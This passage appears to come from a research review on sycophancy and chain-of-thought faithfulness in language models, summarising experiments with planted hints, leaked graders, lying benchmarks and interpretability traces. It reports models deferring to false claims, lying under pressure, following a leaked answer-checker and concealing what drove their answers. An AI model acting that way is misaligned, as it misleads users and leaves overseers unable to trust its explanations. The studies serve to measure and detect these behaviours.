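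Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same tendency in five AI assistants. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. In another test, the user doubted the model's answer without suggesting a different one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

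The usual explanation is that post-training rewards agreement because human raters like it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of responses from a collection of human comparisons published by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthfulness.

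"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also examined the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which predicts how people would rate a response. Across 266 common misconceptions, it rated a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This was a hard test, because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another preference model. Using Claude 2's preference model to choose among responses made some forms of sycophancy worse but reduced the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer.

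More recent work weakens the explanation further. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three collections of human comparisons, including the one from Anthropic. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was valid. Raters are right to reward agreement with true claims, but a model trained on their choices could still learn to agree without learning when agreement is appropriate. Some of the data also favors agreement with false claims, since the Chatbot Arena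 gap reached 23.4 points on false moral or interpersonal claims.

Human ratings also cannot explain sycophancy that appears before a model is trained on them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Every base model (one with only pre-training) already deferred to claims in the prompt, and it ranked sources in the same order as the post-trained models built from it. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. Post-training therefore probably accounts for much of this second behaviour. Deference to claims in the prompt seems to come from learning to predict text, in which a stated answer is often a good guide to what follows.

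### Agreement with false opinions, layer by layer

The largest headline figure comes from *When Truth Is Overridden*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). They tested seven open models of about seven billion parameters each on MMLU, the four-option exam that Zheng and colleagues used. To the questions they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

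This figure measures how often the models chose the option the user claimed was right, not how much the claim changed their answers, but the design allows a rough correction. The experimenters picked the wrong option at random from three, so without the claim a model would have chosen it on about a third of the questions it got wrong. That is 25% of all questions for a model that guesses, and less for a better model. The average shift was therefore at least about 39 points, provided no model did worse than guessing. However, three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were base models with no training as assistants. A weak base model that repeats a letter from its prompt may have had no knowledge of the answer to override.

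Wang and colleagues looked for the layers at which the user's opinion takes effect in two of the better models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an earlier layer's activations to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers, with or without the opinion. The two conditions separated between layers 16 and 19, with the right answer pulling ahead when the prompt left out the opinion and the user's answer pulling ahead when the prompt included it. The probabilities computed from the two prompts differed most around layer 23. Exchanging activations between the prompts at the critical layers could reduce the sycophancy, which suggests that these layers help cause it.

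Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model first arrives at the right answer and then replaces it. But in their measurements, Llama never formed a strong preference for the right answer when the opinion was present. The model may still have had the information. The logit lens only detects information in the form the model would use for its output, and a trained probe might find it in another form.

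### Concealment or revision

A model that agrees with a user's false claim might still have the right answer but not give it, or it might have revised its answer because it took the user's word as evidence. In the first case, the wrong answer is little evidence of what the model knows. In the second, it reflects the model's assessment of the question given the user's claim, and shows that the model was not confident enough in the right answer to keep it.

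If a model changes its answer to accommodate the user, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else, and the answer should depend on whether the user will see it. If the model changes its answer because it treats the claim as evidence, the claim should have some effect whatever its source, and more when the source is reliable.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) added a third condition to separate the effect of the user holding an opinion from the effect of the opinion appearing in the prompt. A model first estimated the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a person identified only by a common first name, and then with the same opinion stated by the user as "I believe". The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable. These are uncertain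 judgements, so the results concern opinions more than established facts. The table gives the average shift toward the opinion in log odds, where a shift of 0.4 would move a probability of 50% to about 60%.

| Model | Shift for a named third party | Further shift when the user holds the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
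| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model moved further for the user than for the third party, which supports the first reading. But the extra shift was large only in the smaller models, and the 1B model's extra shift fell to 0.35 when Atwell and colleagues averaged over several sampled answers. GPT-4o mini moved about four-fifths as far for the third party as for the user. Atwell and colleagues point out that even the movement for the third party may include some accommodation of the user, because a user who reports only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

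The broadest test so far is *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026). In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the prompt, whoever supplied it. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a case of this in which the model gives the user's word too much weight. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was correct, and varied who made the claim. For each question, they used the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

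Every type of source led the models to change some answers. A professor, a textbook or a lookup tool did so far more often than the user, though the user had somewhat more influence than an unnamed acquaintance. The models also followed an anonymous source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched to the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. None of these results would be expected if the models were mainly trying to please the user.

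Wang and colleagues, however, had found that in older and smaller models, the rate of agreement changed by at most 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. The difference may be because the newer models are better at judging sources, or because models give less weight to a user's description of their own expertise than to a reference to a textbook. In either case, the smaller models' agreement looks less like a judgement about evidence than the larger models' does.

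Shapira and colleagues tested whether a user's false claim affects a model's answer because the user is a source of information or because the user is the audience. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The false claim had about the same effect in both. The models had understood the instructions, since they answered questions about them correctly and used them in a second task where the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply. This counts against the idea that models tailor their answers to whoever will see them. But if training had rewarded agreement often enough, a model might agree with users out of habit, even when they won't see the answer. Both conditions also told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have weakened any tendency to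 seek approval in both.

The last experiment looked for shared machinery in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of a model's parameters, or weights, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much less likely sycophantic answers would become if they set it to zero:

estimated effect of removing w = −w × (rate of change of the loss with respect to w)

Shapira and colleagues scored each weight by how much removing it would change the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sycophantic answer. A positive score means that removing the weight makes that answer less likely. Out of several billion weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This reduced sycophancy, including on new questions and with new wording, and left scores on general tasks nearly unchanged. It also made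 the models less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources depend only partly on the same weights.

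Shared weights are weaker evidence for revision than they seem. A model that merely humours the user also has to identify the answer the user endorsed, and it may use the pruned weights to do this for every source. The behavioural results are stronger evidence, and they favour revision as the main explanation in current large models, with a smaller effect specific to the user that remains when other people make the same claim.

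### What resistance costs

If deference to users is part of a general readiness to revise answers, a model that resists users may also resist good information. Shapira and colleagues tested this by making half the set questions that the models had initially got wrong and for which the user or source endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%.

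These figures combine true and false suggestions. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the user's false suggestions, even if it accepted every true one. Opus 5 must have kept its own wrong answer at least 46% of the time when a credible source offered the right one, even if it rejected every false suggestion from those sources. A test that measured only sycophancy would rank Opus 5 far ahead, although the model hardly distinguished between a user's guess and a textbook.

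Opus 5 may be harder for anyone to sway because it is more confident in its answers. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, with and without measures to reduce sycophancy, such as an instruction not to defer to the user. The measures lowered acceptance of the user's claims and of credible sources' claims together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for the two small ones. Bhalla and Gligorić report a more hopeful result on debate questions. Prompting models to consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite nearly eliminated the effect of nudges in most models and, they report, did not suppress responses to real evidence.

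### How much weight a bare assertion deserves

A user's stated belief can be useful evidence, since people learn most of what they know from others, and a model that ignored its users would be a poor assistant. But that evidence may be too weak to justify changing the answer.

Suppose that a model gives its preferred answer R a probability of c and divides the rest evenly among the other options. A user who is right with probability p, and otherwise equally likely to name any wrong option, says that the answer is w. If their mistakes are independent, Bayes' theorem gives:

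odds of w over R after the claim = (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p)

The number of options cancels out, and the odds exceed one only when p is greater than c, so the model should switch only if the user is more likely to be right than it is. If a model is 90% confident in one of four options and a user who is right 60% of the time chooses another, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 81%. It should also raise the probability of the user's option from about 3% to 13%. In the same case, a model that is only 50% confident should switch.

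Rational deference would therefore be common on hard questions and rare on easy ones. This justifies some of the behaviour in these experiments, since Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results on option order also suggest that models often hesitate between two answers, but it is unlikely to justify all of it. For its deference to be rational, Sonnet 5 would have needed good reason to trust an unknown user over its own answer on more than half of the questions it had answered correctly. Users usually ask a question because they are unsure of the answer, and those in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues said they were unsure. The assumption that doubt is evenly spread also doesn't fully hold here, because Shapira and colleagues chose tempting wrong options. A tempting option needs less support to overtake R, but a mistaken user is also more likely to name it, so the user's claim is weaker evidence.

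The opposite assumption, that opinions deserve no weight, is just as hard to defend. Atwell and colleagues also measure how far an opinion pushes a model from the probability that Bayes' theorem requires, given the model's own stated estimates. They calculate that probability from the other evidence in the prompt and leave the opinion out, so movement toward the opinion counts as an error if the model's estimate was already too high and as an improvement if it was too low. They call the improvement being right for the wrong reason. This scoring is fair if the opinion carries no information, but the measure cannot show whether it does.

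The way a user phrases a belief can also make a model more sycophantic. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' replies to questions and to statements with the same content, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in reply to questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in reply to statements. Adding "I believe" to a plain statement increased sycophancy, and "I am convinced" increased it further. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes". Rewriting the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

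The prompts had no clear factual answer, and two language models scored the replies, so this is not factual sycophancy as defined above. Part of the 24-point gap may also come from the design, since a neutral question gives a model no stated position to agree with. The effect of the user's certainty is more informative. If confident people are right more often than hesitant ones, their confidence is evidence, though anyone can express it and a model usually has no record of how often a particular user's confidence was justified. Bhalla and Gligorić, who found a similar effect of certainty, therefore go too far when they argue that a model that responds to certainty without new content is responding to social pressure and not to evidence.

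### What makes a neutral answer the model's own

All these measurements use the answer a model gives without the user's claim as the baseline. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided it also answers related questions consistently.

The benchmark has 1,500 cases, each built around a factual matter such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no matters two more ask about related details. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. If they are consistent and the statement under pressure contradicts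 them, the case counts as a lie. Among well-known models from early 2025 or earlier, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might change a model's mind, such as claims that new evidence supports the false answer. A contradiction in MASK is therefore better evidence than ordinary sycophancy that the model has one answer and gives another. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, using wording meant to release it from its role. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases that counted as clearly honest or dishonest. So models do sometimes conceal answers, in the loose sense that they say one thing but would say another if asked plainly, even if this isn't the main reason they defer to users.

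Calling a false statement a lie also implies that the speaker intended to deceive. Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. A model that writes a press statement for a fictional client may be doing what a novelist does when a character says something false.

A model's answer to a neutral prompt is not necessarily what it believes, either. A neutral prompt still has its own wording and an implied reader, and in the experiments on option order, answers changed without any pressure. The consistency checks in MASK address this, but a system that always predicts what an evaluator would accept, as Friedl and colleagues describe, would pass them. GPT-4o's later admissions don't establish that its first neutral answers were beliefs, because the admissions are also answers to a fairly neutral question and could have the same faults.

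A better reason to give the neutral answer special status is that it might predict what the model does elsewhere. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so sends a traveller looking for the capital to Paris. If the answer given without pressure predicts the model's behaviour in many such situations, while the answer given under pressure predicts only what the model says to that user, there is good reason to treat the first as the model's own. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of predictive power in the most capable models. But researchers need to test for it in each model, and if a model's neutral answers to a question vary, there is no single answer to give special status.

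A correct reply can be stronger evidence of knowledge when the user has suggested a wrong answer than when the prompt is neutral. In the worked example at the start, a correct reply to a neutral prompt raised the probability that the model knows the answer from 50% to 79%. If the user had suggested a wrong option, a model that knows the answer would still be right 60% of the time and one that doesn't only 10%, so a correct reply would raise the probability to 86%. The neutral prompt is the better test only when the reply is wrong, because a model that knows the answer may defer to a misleading suggestion.

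## Explanations that leave out what moved the answer

Premise 3 of the argument is that when something irrelevant changes a model's answer, the model's explanation often doesn't reveal it. Experimenters can't check this by reading explanations alone, because they need another way to know what changed the answer. They usually solve this by introducing the irrelevant influence themselves.

An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. A model can work out that the third side is 13 cm and add the three lengths to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model goes through the same steps but ends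 with 32. The explanation still looks like a derivation, although the final number came from the prompt.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful explanation. Replacing any step with its negation should change the answer. The answer should depend only on the stated steps. The explanation should include every critical cause, and its reasoning should be sound. They concede that soundness isn't strictly necessary, since a model could accurately describe its own bad reasoning.

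*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) uses a more practical definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it lets people predict what the model will do with other relevant inputs. The triangle explanation fails this test because a reader would expect the model to give the same answer without the false line. Researchers can test this kind of faithfulness from outside the model by changing the input and seeing what it answers. They disagree about whether leaving out a cause is enough to make an explanation unfaithful, so the safest interpretation is that most of these experiments measure disclosure, or how often a model mentions a cause that changed its answer.

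### Worked examples whose answer is always A

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023. Prompts often include a few worked examples to show the model what to do. They reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose (A) and used their chains of thought to justify whatever answer was listed there, without mentioning the pattern. The experiment also tested other biases, such as a user suggesting an answer. Across all the biases, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%.

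In an example from Chua, Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered a question about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. It reasoned that spills usually reduce them and chose option A. When the prompt favoured B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. Someone who saw only the second answer could not tell that the model had also argued the opposite.

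Chua and colleagues measured nine biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo by comparing how often it chose a particular wrong answer with and without each bias. A user's suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points. Placing black squares next to the correct answers in the worked examples, and next to a wrong answer in the new question, raised it by 52 points. They then read 1,040 responses that had followed a bias, from the original model and from retrained versions of it. For most biases, no response mentioned the influence. The original model mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of the cases where it had followed one. Checking the logic would often not have revealed the bias either, because in 27.2% of the model's responses on MMLU, the reasoning was biased but logically valid and supported its answer.

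One tested remedy is to train the model to give the same reasoning whether or not the prompt contains a bias. Training on users' suggestions cut the effect of such suggestions by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of eight other biases by 37% on average. This makes explanations more faithful by reducing the influence they leave out, but the trained model was no more likely to disclose any influence that remained.

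### The hint test

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table describes each hint as it would appear if it pointed to answer B.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is B but asks what the model thinks |
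| Earlier answer | The conversation shows the model already having answered B |
| Visual marker | A black square marks the chosen option in ten worked examples, and marks B in the new question |
| Metadata | Tags in front of the question list B as the answer |
| Leaked grader | A piece of code for checking answers accepts only B |
| Unauthorised access | A message says that the model has broken into the system and that the answer is B |

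The experimenter asks the question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose. If the model switches to that option, it has followed the hint. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought in these cases and decides whether it mentions the hint and relies on it.

Some models would have switched anyway, because their answers vary from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that accidental switches are spread evenly over the options. With four options, the correction is:

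share of switches due to the hint = 1 − (switches to the other two options ÷ 2) ÷ switches to the hinted option

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the other two options on 10. Then about five switches to each option are accidental, so the hint caused about 25 of the 30. If the model mentions the hint in 10 cases, the disclosure rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%, not 10 out of 30.

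Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned about 25% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned about 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average, which suggests that brevity did not cause the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

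Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models followed a hint in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. For example, the earlier test gave the user's opinion, while this one gave the opinion of a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject. The model may also have changed since the first experiment, and the judges applied different standards.

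### Newer models and correct hints

Anthropic stopped relying on the hint test because its newer models seemed to ignore the hints. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety testing, reported that the model used hints much less than earlier models did, and "in some settings essentially not at all". Later system cards said that the company had no workable test of this kind.

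Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this in July 2026 by running the test on ten Claude models and 20 others. All 30 followed hints, but the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones, so part of Anthropic's description was right. Wrong hints given as a user's opinion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it followed a wrong visual marker on 24% of questions, and the leaked grader influenced it far more than any other hint. The test could therefore still produce cases to study. Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often among the Claude models, and the newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models matched or exceeded the Claude rates.

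GPT-5.6 models also rarely disclosed the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had disclosed them fairly often. This result is hard to interpret because OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its most recent models. A summary might omit a hint that the full reasoning mentions. That alone wouldn't explain the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, since Redwood Research read summaries for both, but OpenAI may have changed how it produces them.

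The most important result for judging what a model knows is that all 30 models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median difference of about 34 percentage points. All 30 also followed hints less often when the hint was wrong.

Two features of the design inflate this difference. The first is that the judge required a model to rely on the hint as well as mention it, and reliance is hard to detect when the rest of the reasoning is sound. Counting mentions alone reduced the median difference to 21 points. The second is the correction for chance. An experimenter can test a correct hint only on a question the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on another try without help. Accidental switches therefore go mostly to the hinted option instead of spreading evenly, and they look like undisclosed use of the hint. When Redwood Research asked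 each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model ever answered correctly, the median difference was 19 points. Applying both checks might shrink it further, and there were few correct-hint cases to begin with, between 14 and 63 MMLU questions for most models.

Still, the direction was the same for every model, and Young reports that an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers found a larger difference. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is probably because a model can usually find a good argument for a right answer it has been given, but may find no argument for a wrong one except the hint itself. If so, models are least likely to disclose a hint when doing so would matter most to someone assessing their knowledge. In the worked example at the start, a correct answer was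 weak evidence of knowledge because the user had already supplied it, but a sound derivation that doesn't mention the user makes that answer look like strong evidence.

Redwood Research's replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than they had reported and disclosed them far more often. A person designed and checked the replication's experiments, but an AI system ran them. That person was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

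### How the judge affects the result

Part of the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1 comes from the choice of judge model. When Redwood Research replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the much older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the disclosure rate on the same transcripts fell to near the original 39%.

In one of the disputed transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a doctor should do when a competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin. A leaked grader accepted only B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly favoured C, offering insulin and letting her refuse. It noted several times that the grader required B and considered going along with it, but ended on C. It then answered B, arguing that a guardian would ensure an independent evaluation. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted this as disclosure because the reasoning cited the grader and the answer followed it.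 The other, Claude 3 Opus, did not, because the reasoning had argued against relying on the grader. Both verdicts are defensible, since the full chain of thought would lead a reader to suspect the grader's influence but the final reply doesn't reveal it.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of judging disclosure on the 10,276 cases in which the 12 open models followed a hint. The first was a search for phrases such as "the professor suggested", with any match counted as disclosure, and it gave an overall disclosure rate of 74.4%. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match, which raised the rate to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and the rate was 69.7%. The table compares the second and third methods for each type of hint. It leaves out the visual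 hint, which Young replaced with a reordering of the options.

| Hint | Followed hints | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods disagree most about the expert's opinion. In 883 cases the phrase search and panel found disclosure and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases they then presented their answer as the result of independent reasoning. A mention is enough to show that the model noticed the opinion, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the opinion decided the answer. The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B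 ranks first of the 12 by phrase search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

A more basic problem is that every judge has to decide from the explanation's text whether the answer depended on a hint, when the question is whether that text reveals what the answer depended on. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and "often" in premise 3 has no single value. It could mean 5% of followed hints for DeepSeek-R1 with the most lenient method, 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, or 61% in the original experiment. Comparisons within a study are safer if they hold when the judge or standard changes, as Redwood Research's comparison of correct and wrong hints did.

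How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the judge reads. When Young ran separate keyword searches on the 12 models' reasoning and final replies, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but replies may omit it because they usually argue for the answer rather than describe how the model reached it. Either way, people who see only the reply miss most of the acknowledgements that these studies count.

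### Asking about the hint afterwards

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models with planted hints. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't a disclosure rate in the sense used above. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the information and choose not to report it.

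That conclusion goes too far, because the question and its hint were still in the conversation. A model could find the hint when asked, even if the hint had played no part in its first answer. Models may also tend to say yes when asked about a hint. In a related condition, Mehta told models to look for hints before answering and to report any they found. The models seemed to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. This figure is uncertain because the scoring relied on words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear when a model says there are no hints. Testing whether models can report on their own earlier processing at all would require experiments designed for that purpose.

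### Where the cue comes from

In most hint tests, the cue is part of the user's message. Many current systems also collect information with tools, for example by searching a user's email, and the results can contain a cue. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether models' disclosure of a cue depends on how it reaches them (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*).

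The questions asked for an opinion or advice, for instance on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The cue revealed a user preference, such as a liberal or conservative leaning. The same text appeared in the user's message in one condition and in a tool's output in another. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others were raw material, such as chat messages or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The measure required the chain of thought to state a decision to fit the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference.

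All 15 open models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed the cue less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated, even when the two versions were about equally clear. A second judge gave every model a higher disclosure rate, but both patterns remained.

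Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the same model took a firm position without the cue, which removes some of the answers that matched the user's preference by coincidence. But a model with no firm position may still happen to choose the side the user prefers. These answers wouldn't mention tailoring, and they would make up a larger share of the matches in the tool condition, where models followed the cue less often. Coincidence can't easily explain the whole result, though. Coincidental matches should be about equally common in both conditions, but in every model, the share of all answers that matched the preference without disclosure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools.

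Instructions did not reliably fix this. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message increased. Telling models that a system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. Mehta found no significant effect from a similar warning.

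These cues concern preferences, and it may be proper to adapt advice to a user's preferences. The results are therefore better evidence about what explanations disclose than about whether the models abandoned something they knew. They also suggest that explanations tend to disclose the most in the usual hint test, where the cue is in the user's message.

### Contradictory explanations without a planted cue

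Experiments with planted hints don't show whether explanations go wrong in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for cases without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) by asking models to compare two things in both orders. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" must have opposite answers, so a model that usually answers no to both is wrong about one of them, and researchers can compare its two explanations.

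Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

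Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of the same type, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from one half.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this tendency.

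The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. A much higher limit raised Sonnet's rate slightly. On some questions where it had declined to answer for lack of information, it made up reasons to say yes or no.

These percentages are far below the rates of non-disclosure in hint tests, but they measure something different. A hint test counts only answers that a hint has changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many where the model knew the answer. They also count only strong and consistent contradictions.

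Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the question's wording inclines the model toward yes or no, and that the model then constructs a justification. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls. Models often gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question, and an explanation that reports the date the model recalled may be faithful even if the date is wrong. Different recall can't explain the river example, in which both answers placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina and only the standard for "south" changed. They also found that a model's activations partly encoded its tendency toward yes or no before it began to reason. They describe the evidence on causes as preliminary.

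A model that contradicts itself like this does not know, in the behavioural sense, which place is further south. Each of its explanations is reasonable when read alone, so a reader who sees only one would not notice the problem. Asking the reverse question reveals it, and requires neither a planted hint nor access to the model's activations.

### Comparing an explanation with the computation

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred the cause of an answer from changes in the input. A 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, instead traced part of the model's computation. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and mapped how these features affected one another and the output.

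Researchers found that the model used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the result. In it, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two processes gave 95.

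When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model was right that the last digit came from adding 6 and 9, but they found that it had roughly estimated the whole sum rather than carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

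They also tested whether the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The feature was active in a journal citation where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through adjustments to its parameters that no text describes. A model can therefore give a correct answer and a wrong explanation even when there is no outside influence to hide.

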